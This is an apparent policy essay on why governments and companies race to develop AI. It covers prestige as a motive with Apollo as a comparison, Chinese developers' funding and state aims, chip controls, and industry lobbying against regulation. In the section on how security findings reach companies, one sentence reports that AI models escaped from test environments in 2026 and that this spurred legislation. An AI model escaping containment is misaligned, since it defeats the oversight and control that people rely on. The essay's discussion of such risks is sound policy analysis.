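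Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. This is a reporter's judgement, but the motive would be ordinary. SpacePolicyOnline's *JFK Library Releases Tape of JFK-Webb Meeting in Sept. 1963* reports that Kennedy asked at that meeting how much of Apollo NASA would complete while he was president. The moon landing came six months after a second Kennedy term would have ended. A president who thinks about his legacy wants results before he leaves office. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and his successor may want to be remembered for something else.

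The administration has also put control of AI technology ahead of prestige at least once. Its export restrictions led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, which temporarily took two of the country's most impressive products off the market. A government that cared mainly about being seen to lead would have wanted the world to use them, though officials may have expected other American models to preserve the country's image as the leader.

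### National AI programmes outside the two leading countries

Many other governments want their own AI, but few can hope to overtake the United States or China. Some compete in narrower rankings instead.

The Gulf states offer the best examples of countries using AI for prestige. The United Arab Emirates appointed a minister for artificial intelligence in 2017, before most governments had an AI policy. That year Saudi Arabia announced that it had given citizenship to Sophia, a talking robot with no military value. In 2023 a state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon, an open-weight model, and advertised its first place on Hugging Face's ranking of such models. Releasing a model that rivals can copy makes little sense militarily, but it can make commercial sense for countries that want to attract engineers and investors before their oil income declines. Saudi Arabia's newer AI company,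 Humain, plans large data centres that could earn money from foreign customers.

European leaders talk more about dependence. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for a few very large computing centres. Officials worry that a foreign government could cut off services that European companies and public offices rely on. This security concern is unrelated to a disarming strike and would remain if deterrence held. The plan is also partly about prestige, since the Commission wants Europe to become an "AI continent" and announced the money at a summit in Paris, where France was promoting €109 billion of mostly private investment.

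India approved a five-year AI programme in March 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion. Much of it pays for shared computing power, and the government has also backed Indian companies that build models for the country's many languages. American developers have served those languages less well, so the models would be useful even if nobody abroad noticed them. India served its international standing more directly by hosting a global AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

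These programmes are small compared with private spending in the United States. India's five-year budget is less than 0.2 per cent of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest in 2026, and the €20 billion for European computing centres is about 3 per cent. Neither programme could set the pace of frontier AI, though both add to the demand for chips. The Gulf states may have more influence as investors. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has bought stakes in OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Such a fund might accept a lower return to raise its country's standing, but these purchases don't show that it did, since an investor who wanted only profit could have bought the same shares.

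### Whether prestige is only decoration

A sceptic can accept these examples and still think that prestige explains very little. Politicians like to talk about greatness, and a call to lead the world wins more applause than a call for cheaper electricity for data centres. Gilpin's definition of prestige as a reputation for power supports a version of this objection, because a leader who seeks such a reputation is trying to make threats and promises more credible, which is a security aim. Webb made this argument to Kennedy in 1962, suggesting that John Glenn's orbital flight might have helped during the Cuban missile crisis by demonstrating American technical ability.

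The case for prestige as a motive is weaker for AI than for Apollo. A moon landing had little commercial or military use, so almost nothing except prestige could justify its cost. AI writes software, finds security flaws and earns tens of billions of dollars. A government that wanted only economic growth or only better weapons would still support it, so prestige may not be needed to explain anything governments do to advance AI.

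Private records would help separate the motives. Kennedy's public speeches about space were romantic, but the tape and memoranda revealed his political calculation. Comparable records about AI are mostly unavailable, so outsiders have to rely on speeches and journalists' accounts. If such records eventually show officials worrying about which country announces AGI first and hardly discussing how to use it, prestige would look like a real cause. If officials instead discussed missile defence or tax revenue, the sceptic would be right.

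The best early evidence of whether a government wants prestige comes from choices that force it to give something up. Suppose a ministry can either pay for a national model that ranks well on a famous benchmark or spend the same money adapting a foreign open-weight model that its hospitals need. Choosing the national model would suggest that it wanted prestige, unless it feared losing access to foreign models. But an open-weight model running on a country's own computers keeps working if relations break down, so a government that wanted only independence could often use one and save the cost of training its own.

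A government's reaction to a rival's success is also evidence of its motives. A government that cares about rank should react most strongly to famous advances, while one that cares about security should react most strongly to dangerous ones. The clearest test would be Washington's response to a Chinese system that won worldwide attention but gave China no military advantage. A large emergency programme would be hard to explain without prestige, although officials could sincerely mistake a famous system for a dangerous one, as many people did after Gagarin's flight.

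A change in beliefs about deterrence would test whether officials want to lead in AI for strategic reasons. If they accepted that AI could not disarm a nuclear rival and then cared less about who led, their talk of leadership had probably rested on the strategic case. If they kept demanding first place with the same urgency, either prestige or economic growth would have to explain it. Khong Yuen Foong, a political scientist whose work the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2019) summarises, would expect the demands to continue, because he builds on Gilpin and sees the rivalry between the United States and China mainly as a contest for prestige.

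### What prestige can change when companies pay

A politician can gain prestige from a private project without affecting its speed. In January 2025, Trump held a White House event to present Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to invest up to $500 billion in data centres over four years. The government put in no money, and builders were already at work on the first site in Texas, so the announcement alone would have changed only the publicity. But Trump also promised to use emergency powers to help the project get electricity, and faster power connections could bring a data centre into service months earlier.

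The decision rule for companies can include this effect as a term P, the gain to a company from favours that the government grants for the sake of prestige. The company then races if C + S + P > R. In the earlier example with a high accident risk, the company slowed down once the strategic gain S fell to zero, because the commercial gain C was $20 billion and the expected loss R was $21 billion. If P is $2 billion, C + P is $22 billion and the company keeps racing. Officials could provide P just by keeping the permits and exemptions they had granted out of fear of China and justifying them by national leadership instead. If the government offers only speeches and a new name, P is close to zero and the company still slows down.

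Prestige probably affects public releases more than research inside companies. A model kept inside the laboratory cannot impress other countries, even if it is useful to the armed forces. If the strategic case weakened and prestige remained, a government would have less reason to keep strong models secret and more reason to display them publicly. It might press a company to launch a model before the safety team was ready, but it might also tolerate slower internal research as long as no rival appeared to overtake.

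Apollo shows that prestige can greatly speed up a technology when the state pays. Without Kennedy's decision, there would probably have been no Moon landing in the 1960s. But once the programme was running, more money might have achieved little. NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight* concludes that an extra $440 million would probably not have brought the landing forward, because the lunar module was not ready until the summer of 1969 and its designers had technical problems that money could not solve. AI developers already have plenty of private money, so they may likewise gain less from public funds than from electricity and permits, which are harder to buy.

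The deadline also led NASA to do less safety testing. In September 1963 George Mueller, the new head of human spaceflight, calculated that the first landing might not take place until 1971. To meet Kennedy's goal, he cut the planned uncrewed test flights of the largest rocket from six to three, and NASA flew only two. The shorter test program worked, but it left fewer chances to find faults before a crew was on board. A president who wanted a historic AI system before leaving office could put similar pressure on safety testing, even if companies supplied all the money.

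A visible defeat might suddenly increase the pressure. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones at an apparently much lower cost, and Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. Kennedy had responded to Gagarin's flight by asking Congress for billions of dollars, but after DeepSeek's release most of the additional money came from American companies, which raised their planned investment. They had strong commercial reasons to do so, so it is hard to tell whether national embarrassment contributed.

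It was also unclear whether the Soviet Union was racing Kennedy to the Moon. According to NASA's account, there was no solid evidence in late 1962 that it had a lunar programme, and it had not yet committed itself to a landing. In June 1961 and again in September 1963, Kennedy proposed to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that their countries go to the Moon together. This would have meant giving up the chance to win, but it would also have removed the risk of losing and saved a great deal of money. Khrushchev showed little interest either time. Leaders who want AI mainly for prestige might accept a similar bargain and slow down together, provided that none of them appeared to have been forced into it.

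## What drives AI development in China

A shared slowdown in AI would need China's cooperation, just as Kennedy's proposal needed the Soviet Union's. American executives and officials often cite Chinese progress as their reason for not slowing down. If Chinese developers are hurrying because Beijing fears a military defeat, better news about nuclear deterrence might slow them as well. If they are hurrying to win customers and satisfy investors, that news would have little effect. These motives are harder to separate in China than in the United States because state bodies own parts of some developers.

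### How Chinese developers raise money

Z.ai, a Beijing developer formerly known as Zhipu AI, depends heavily on the stock market. It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and sold about $4 billion of new shares in July. In September it raised another $5 billion, about $2 billion from new shares and $3 billion from convertible bonds, according to Reuters' *China's Z.AI raises $5 billion from new share, convertible bond sales* (2026). The bonds pay no interest and fall due in September 2027. Holders can convert them into shares at HK$892.50 each, which is worthwhile only if the shares trade above that price.

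Z.ai's share price was HK$740 on 17 September, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Gains as Chinese AI Giant Raises Revenue Forecast* (2026). If it doesn't rise by about a fifth from that level, the company may have to repay some $3 billion within a year. This gives Z.ai a good reason to release an impressive model before then.

Z.ai's investors had already changed their minds once. Its shares began trading at HK$116.20, reached HK$2,980 in June and had lost three-quarters of that value by September. Yicai Global's *Z.AI’s Shares Sink on Plan to Raise USD5 Billion* (2026) reported that they fell by up to 10.5 per cent on the first trading day after the company announced the September sale of new shares. American executives had called for slower AI development that same weekend, but the sale probably explains most of the fall, because the share price dropped to about HK$710, close to the HK$714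 at which Z.ai was selling the new shares.

Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, had annualised revenue of $300 million in June 2026. A funding round in July valued it at more than $30 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months*). That is about 100 times its revenue, compared with roughly 19 times for Anthropic at its listing. By September the valuation had reached $50 billion and Moonshot had applied to list in Hong Kong, hoping to raise $3 billion (China Money Network, 2026, *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise*). Kitson (2026), in *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion*, expected the listing in the first quarter of 2027. Moonshot's investors include Alibaba and Tencent, and the state-owned operator China Mobile joined a round of over $2 billion in May.

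DeepSeek long relied on the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng, for funding. In June 2026, it raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) in its first outside round (Li, 2026, *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*). Liang put in enough of the money himself to keep control, and the main outside backers were Tencent and the battery maker CATL (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). In October, DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion more. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reported that the investors included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions.

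These rounds add up to about $34 billion, less than half of what Anthropic raised in its listing. China's large technology companies fund their models with money from their other businesses, but they too spend less than their American counterparts. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to invest at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, in cloud computing and AI over three years. Amazon plans to spend four times as much in 2026 alone.

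### Customers, open weights and state support

Chinese developers earn little at home. Alvin Wang Graylin, who visited Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, found that Chinese customers pay for video generation but hardly at all for text and general assistants, so developers increasingly depend on sales abroad (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). The exhibition featured more than 100 models in 2025 and far fewer in 2026.

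Chinese companies compete abroad mainly on price. In *Two Loops* (2026), the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, describes steep discounts compared with American models. Many companies also release their models with open weights. Kyle Chan explains in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) that they give away the model to attract users, then charge for support and for integrating it into other software.

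Open weights also suit a company that is short of chips, because customers can run the model on their own computers. Moonshot was discussing a similar arrangement with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which would host Kimi and share the revenue. But open releases make it harder for a company to slow down alone, because Chinese developers learn quickly from one another's published work. A company that waits six months may find that several rivals have caught up.

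State support makes it cheaper for companies to develop AI quickly. Local governments offer them offices, some computing power and introductions to senior officials. Graylin writes that superiors judge these governments by jobs, growth in business and taxes, innovation and social stability, none of which depends on the nuclear balance. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a forum of specialists, Charles Sun of Yale reports that subsidies have halved electricity costs for some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. Paul Triolo adds that loans to small and medium-sized technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan, over $500 billion, by the end of 2025. That figure covers all kinds of technology, so it doesn't show how much went to AI.

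Central and local governments also want to own shares in start-ups. According to Graylin, founders who hope to sell abroad often resist because foreign customers may distrust a company that the Chinese state partly owns.

### What the government wants from AI

The government's clearest aim is to get the whole economy to use AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" programme for spreading AI through science, industry, consumer products and public services. Officials want new AI devices and agents to reach 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Singer warns in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that rapid adoption could bring social unrest as well as growth. Unrest might lead officials to slow adoption for reasons unrelated to military security.

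AI also has a much larger place in the five-year plan to 2030, which the government published in March 2026. Martin Chorzempa, writing in the DigiChina forum, counted 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the previous plan. The government wants China to make its own chips and software so that no foreign country can cut it off. It also wants to waste less of its existing computing power by connecting data centres in a national network and moving companies onto public clouds. Kendra Schaefer, another contributor, cites an estimated rate of cloud use of about 28 per cent in China and 60 per cent in the United States. She attributes the gap to state-owned companies and government agencies, which habitually run software on their own premises.

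Military aims are harder to assess because the armed forces publish little about their programmes. The government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that intelligent warfare was on the horizon. Chinese companies also sell technology to civilian and military customers. The five-year plan contains military metaphors, such as storming fortified positions, but Chorzempa found them in passages about technological competition.

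If Beijing became confident that AI could not disarm its nuclear forces, most of these aims would remain. Factories would still need to become more productive, and the United States could still withhold chips. The armed forces would still want AI for a conflict over Taiwan, though they might feel less need to match every American advance immediately.

### The dispute over AGI

Specialists disagree about whether China's government is also racing to AGI. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) makes the fullest case that it is. It traces the goal to a 2017 national plan that listed general AI among its research topics. Beijing's city government backed a dedicated AGI institute in 2020, and other local governments followed with competitions and subsidies. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, to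 "win the advantage" in AI. The Jamestown Foundation argues that adoption and AGI are parts of one programme, in which everyday uses of AI produce the income and political support for advanced research.

Much of this argument depends on finding AGI in documents that do not name it. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, pointed out in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy* that the AI Plus document never mentions AGI. He thought the government was aware of AGI but cared more about putting AI to use. The sceptic in ChinaTalk's written debate *Is China racing to develop AGI?* argues that Chinese leaders have supported AI for a decade, but for most of that time they wanted facial recognition, self-driving cars and automated factories.

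The five-year plan contains the term *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. Johanna Costigan, in the DigiChina forum, prefers "general-purpose AI". Qian (2026), in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, prefers "AGI" because the next sentence of the plan uses a different term for general-purpose models, and this reading seems more likely. But the plan only encourages researchers to "explore" ways to reach AGI, while it calls for accelerating many other things. The government's work report for 2026 doesn't mention AGI.

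Beijing's chip policy is stronger evidence for the sceptics. When Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, Beijing limited imports to protect Chinese chipmakers, as Chan notes. A government that believed a few months' lead would decide the contest would probably have bought as many chips as it could. Beijing might still be planning for a longer race in which its own chips matter more.

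Some companies are more ambitious than the government. DeepSeek's founder, Liang, repeatedly told investors in May 2026 that he remained committed to AGI, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). Z.ai said it would spend about 60 per cent of the money it raised in September on its next models and a "fully self-training system". MiniMax, which other Chinese developers regard as purely commercial, claimed in February that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code.

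Qian concludes that Western analysts focus too much on the word AGI, because Chinese developers can automate AI research without announcing it as a step towards AGI. Many Chinese scientists also expect AGI to require robots that learn from the physical world, which would take longer than automating software research. Graylin found that Chinese developers usually use AGI to mean something modest, a system "smart enough to do human work".

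The evidence suggests that the Chinese government wants to lead in AI generally and lets companies pursue AGI, rather than running a national race to build AGI first. This could change. Zheng Nanning, a professor who advocates AGI, briefed the Politburo in April 2025, and Qian sees scientists like him gaining influence. But for now, Chinese developers would have commercial reasons to continue even if Beijing decided that AGI had little military value.

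### DeepSeek and national prestige

China's government celebrated DeepSeek almost immediately. On 20 January 2025, the day the company released its R1 model, Liang attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang. Within a week DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. Feng Ji, who produced the hit Chinese video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, said the company's achievement could change the nation's fortunes. In February Liang was among the entrepreneurs who met Xi, and hospitals, carmakers and city governments hurried to announce that they were using the model.

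Some of this enthusiasm was practical, since R1 was cheap and good. Local officials also had reason to copy whatever their superiors praised. But R1 had symbolic value that an equally useful factory system would have lacked, because it showed that a Chinese company could nearly match the best American ones despite the chip controls.

DeepSeek took no outside money for another 17 months after the praise, so the praise did not immediately help it buy more chips. When it did raise money, prestige probably helped. Graylin writes that DeepSeek has no conventional business model, and that its valuation rests on its fame as a national champion and the expectation of state support. If he is right, investors are paying partly for the company's standing, and DeepSeek can spend that money on research. That would link prestige to the pace of development more directly than President Trump's renaming of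 AI does.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, just before the Shanghai conference. Xi gave the keynote there for the first time in the event's nine-year history and promoted a new international AI organisation. It has 29 founding members, none of them a major Western democracy. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes this as a bid to write the rules for AI, strengthened by the quality of the latest Chinese models.

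China can also gain prestige by having the most widely used models. In *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), Global Times proudly cites a report that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face, more than American ones. A country can lead that ranking with models that are cheap, open and slightly behind the frontier. Kristy Loke, writing with Graylin, thinks Xi's emphasis on openness amounts to rejecting the idea that a lead of a few months is decisive. But a country that is behind would find that position convenient even if its leaders didn't believe it.

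In July, Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese authorities were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most capable models, but the developers Graylin met said nobody had pressed them to stop releasing open weights. If Beijing imposed such limits, it would give up some prestige and foreign revenue for security, and that would be much better evidence of its priorities than a speech.

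### Chinese reactions to the American calls for pacing

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Amodei called for slower AI development and said a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation. He also wanted the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Most Chinese replies focused on the chip restrictions.

Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded two days later that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global rules for AI, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He did not say whether China would slow down. The Commerce Ministry accused the United States of seeking a monopoly in AI, but in response to a separate American complaint that Chinese developers were copying US models. The head of the Ministry of State Security had called for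 faster work on a system to prevent AI security risks. Chinese officials had therefore rejected Amodei's terms but not AI safety itself. AI was on the agenda when Trump and Xi met later that month.

State media were harsher. Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial. Its longer article on 18 September argued that the American companies wanted to protect their market dominance. It noted that Amodei had published his essay a day after news broke that Anthropic planned to list its shares, and that Anthropic was still signing enormous contracts for computing power. OpenAI had supported the slowdown within days of launching its Astra model. The Chinese analysts Global Times interviewed added that large companies could afford safety tests and audits that would ruin smaller ones.

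The point about costs is serious, and American critics make it too. An established company can gain from an expensive rule if the rule hurts its rivals more. The timing of the listing proves less, because a company that wanted only a high share price would hardly tell investors that it should grow more slowly. Anthropic's decision in November to postpone training a model also weakens the charge that it was only talking. But Global Times had reason to be suspicious of a proposal under which both countries would slow down but only one would go without advanced chips.

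Chinese companies were much quieter in public. At the Shanghai conference two months earlier, the developers Graylin met had mostly treated safety as a matter of obeying government rules. Several told him that if Washington cared about safety, it would let them have more chips, since companies short of computing power do less testing. This argument is partly self-serving, because a developer with more chips might use them all for training.

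Some Chinese scientists hold views closer to those of the Americans who want to slow down. Triolo and Graylin describe a Beijing group, led by Zeng Yi, that studies catastrophic and even existential risks from AI. Zhou Bowen's laboratory in Shanghai builds tests for advanced models, though it also develops models and has no clear power to inspect other companies' models. Several people at the conference supported an international standard for safety tests, similar to the system for nuclear energy. They spoke before the September appeals, so their interest in testing doesn't mean they would accept a limit on speed.

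### How chip controls affect ability and motive

American export controls limit how fast Chinese developers can progress. Chinese specialists told Graylin that Huawei's AI chips were about two generations behind the best foreign ones. Developers still train their strongest models mostly on Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, and they lose time adapting their software to Chinese hardware. Huawei is trying to compensate for weaker chips by linking as many as 8,192 of them into one system, which helps with training but is less efficient for serving customers.

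In November 2026 the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic were also making distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers) harder. Together, these measures delayed Z.ai's GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months but expects to need at least 12 months if it loses all access to foreign computing power.

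Suppose a Chinese developer is six months behind American companies and controls cut its pace in half. After a year it will have made six months' worth of progress, so it will be 12 months behind if the Americans keep their pace. If they also work at half speed that year, they will keep their six-month lead. Controls could therefore make it safer for American companies to slow down, if they chose to.

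The real effect may be smaller. A developer that releases half as many models can put more work into each, and Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) suggests that distillation could make up for some of the missing chips. Developers might also find new ways to rent chips or get more out of the ones they have. Graylin thinks the controls do hurt Chinese companies, but that tightening them further will bring less and less benefit because the companies have learned to work around them.

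The same controls make China more eager to move fast. The previous five-year plan, written before the main American restrictions, treated chips and AI as part of economic modernisation. Triolo finds that the new one focuses much more on security and on removing foreign bottlenecks. Beijing's fear of losing access to chips does not depend on whether AI can find submarines, so it would persist even if views on nuclear deterrence changed. Acting on that fear may even slow AI development in the short run, as the limits on H200 imports did, but a large domestic chip industry would let Chinese developers speed up later.

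Controls also make it harder to agree on the pace of AI development. Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, asked what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States was restricting China's computing power. If both countries promised to improve their models at the same rate, China would stay behind. Beijing would much prefer an American slowdown that left Chinese companies free to catch up.

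The Chinese contacts Graylin met in July most often asked the United States to remove companies from its sanctions and export-control lists. Removing a few companies might persuade Beijing to accept inspections or a limit on training, but those companies could use their better access to chips to train models faster until the limit took effect.

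## How a changed security assessment would reach the companies

Even if Beijing agreed to slow down, Washington would still have to get American companies to do the same. A finding that nuclear deterrence survives advanced AI would not do this by itself. It would have to pass through five steps:

1. Analysts conclude that deterrence holds.
2. Officials accept the conclusion.
3. Officials change policy because of it.
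4. The new policy changes what speed costs the companies, or what they are allowed to do.
5. The companies develop AI more slowly.

The chain can break at any step. Policy can also change for other reasons, without lawmakers first being convinced that submarines would stay hidden. In 2026, members of Congress drafted strong AI bills because models had escaped from test environments.

### Persuading officials

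The first step needs broad agreement among specialists, which does not exist. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect deterrence to survive, while Pimpale thinks a large enough AI lead could defeat it. The people who know most about finding submarines work with classified data and can't publish it. Analysts are also likely to conclude only that deterrence holds if progress is gradual. Officials might take that as a reason to slow everyone down to prevent a sudden leap, or as a reason to make sure the United States leaps first.

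Officials also respond more readily to events than to analysis. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the White House had dismissed national security risks from AI for months, and that its officials changed their tone remarkably after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that finds software flaws, in April 2026. A report that submarines are as hard to find as they were last year gives officials no such event to respond to. Officials also risk far more blame for playing down a threat than for exaggerating it.

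### What companies tell the government

Much of what officials hear about the Chinese threat comes from companies that would gain from lighter rules. In early 2025 the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes the replies of four large companies:

| Company | What it wrote about the contest | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
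| OpenAI | The Chinese Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030" | A voluntary partnership with the federal government and relief from state rules |
| Google | Policy decisions will determine the outcome of a global competition | A federal law that overrides state laws on frontier models |
| Anthropic | China is building powerful systems with military uses | Fewer barriers to deployment, more energy, and a government able to test powerful models quickly |
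| Amazon | Open markets serve both economic and security interests | Policies that favour open markets and "technological dynamism" |

OpenAI argued that state rules could harm both economic competitiveness and national security, but it could have made the same request without mentioning security. Anthropic's reply shows that a company can also cite the threat from China to ask for a larger government role, in this case the public staff and money needed to test powerful models.

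AI lobbying has grown quickly. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). In the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI employed 307 lobbyists, more than one for every two members of Congress, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic spent $1.6 million on lobbying that quarter and OpenAI spent $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the second quarter, Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, according to Quartz (2026).

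The $130 million is tiny for the industry, at less than 0.02 per cent of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest in 2026. It covers all AI lobbying, and companies have to disclose the subjects they raise but not their arguments. Anthropic's subjects in the second quarter included export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026), so some of the money paid for lobbying in favour of rules.

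The evidence that companies cite China to resist regulation is more direct. Meta spent over $85 million on the American Edge Project, which ran advertisements describing AI rules as "pro-China legislation", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*. The investor Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers who favour regulating AI change their position when he brings up China. Andreessen may overestimate how persuasive he is, and Responsible Statecraft opposes the arms race, but lobbyists would probably stop using the argument if it didn't work.

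Companies and their investors also spend on elections. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour safeguards. Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety law, was a top target of the industry and lost his race for Congress, though the result of one local race has many causes. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) puts the money in the wider fight over AI rules at hundreds of millions of dollars.

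### The argument of *Mutually Assured Deregulation*

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the use of the arms race against safety rules the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters want to win first and regulate later. He argues that this makes sense only if three assumptions are all true:

- **A lead lasts.** A period of fast, unregulated development must produce an advantage that rivals can't quickly erase.
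- **Rules slow companies down.** Removing them must save enough time to matter in the race.
- **Winning brings security.** The benefits of arriving first must exceed the new dangers that hasty development creates.

Abiri disputes the first assumption by citing a ranking based on users' comparisons of models' answers. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. This happened even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power and its companies attracted $109 billion of private investment in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China. Methods spread through published research, open-weight models and researchers who change jobs. On the second assumption, he argues that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty. On the third, he thinks hasty development would make cyberattacks,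 biological weapons and loss of control over AI more likely.

He finds a similar pattern in Beijing. In 2023 Chinese regulators dropped a plan to license every generative AI service in advance, although they kept security assessments and strict controls on content. When each country relaxes its rules out of fear of the other, both end up less safe, which is what his title means. He admits the Chinese evidence is circumstantial because outsiders can't see how officials there make decisions.

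The short lead can also be a reason to keep racing. If Chinese developers are about seven months behind, as Pimpale estimates, American companies would lose their lead by standing still for a year. Abiri's figures also predate the chip restrictions of November 2026, which delayed some Chinese models.

Abiri accepts that the sacrifice might be rational if one year of superiority brought decisive strategic benefits. The ability to launch a disarming strike would be such a benefit, so his argument is much stronger if deterrence holds. A shift in the security assessment towards deterrence holding would therefore help advocates of regulation, even if they never mentioned nuclear weapons.

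His second point is a problem for anyone who hopes that rules would slow AI down. If good rules delay companies only a little, governments can adopt them without losing the race, but the rules won't change the pace much either.

### Whether executives believe in the threat

Executives can sincerely believe an argument that benefits their company. Amodei told Congress in 2023 that AI would pose "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two to three years. In September 2026, while calling for slower development, he wrote that a Chinese lead could let China dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. An executive who mentioned China only to avoid regulation would have had no reason to also call for a slowdown. But Amodei also wanted restrictions on his Chinese competitors, so his beliefs still align with his company's interests.

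China has also made real progress in AI. The Diplomat's *US Tech Companies Embrace AI ‘Arms Race’ With China* stresses that American executives gain financially from talk of an arms race, but it also reports that DeepSeek's R1 model changed minds. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had thought the United States was two to three years ahead of China, but he called R1 a turning point after it appeared in January 2025.

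Fear of China can also hurt the industry. In 2025, new export restrictions cost Nvidia about $8 billion in sales in one quarter. A chipmaker that wants to sell to China would benefit if officials worried less about the country.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) takes Amodei's belief seriously and disputes the reasoning behind it. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, and that it needs drones and cyber defences. But he calls the argument from an AI lead to military domination an "incomplete link chain". A lead matters militarily only if it lets one side do something the other can't counter, and one country might have the best model while the other has more factories, better robots or more working drones.

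Executives who sincerely fear a disarming strike should relax somewhat if analysts show that it is impossible, but those who use the threat mainly to avoid rules would look for another argument. The two groups would be hard to tell apart from the outside, because sincere executives may also have other reasons for concern. Amodei's worry about drones, for instance, does not depend on nuclear weapons.

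### A reason to build and a reason not to regulate

The strategic case for racing can speed up AI development by leading armed forces that fear falling behind to buy more AI, and by giving officials a reason not to regulate it. Military demand is a tiny part of the American market, as the spending figures showed, so most of the effect probably comes from governments deciding not to regulate.

Politicians openly cite competition with China as a reason not to slow or restrict AI development. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing in 2025, he said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" rather than impose European-style rules. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump has resisted calls for a slowdown because he worries that China would gain an advantage.

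If this is right, a more reassuring assessment of nuclear deterrence would matter mainly by removing an objection to regulation. Few companies would lose customers, but legislators who wanted a safety law would no longer have to answer the claim that the country might lose its nuclear deterrent because of a few months' delay.

A strong local interest can defeat the strategic argument for racing China even while people still believe it. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and supporters warned that the United States would lose the race to China without it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Many senators wanted to protect their states' powers, and some wanted to protect children or musicians.

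National security can also become a reason to regulate. If officials worry that an American model might attack a power grid or help someone make a biological weapon, they have a security argument for testing it. Bullock saw this kind of change after Mythos. In a letter of 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other groups cited national security when they asked the Senate for binding standards.

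### What could replace the military argument

Opponents of regulation would still have economic arguments if the security case for racing weakened. They relied widely on such arguments against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made developers liable for some catastrophic harms. Responsible Statecraft contrasts this with Washington, where national security arguments were more effective. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. A state has no nuclear deterrent to protect, so the episode shows that the industry can win without the military argument, at least where it employs many people and pays a lot of tax.

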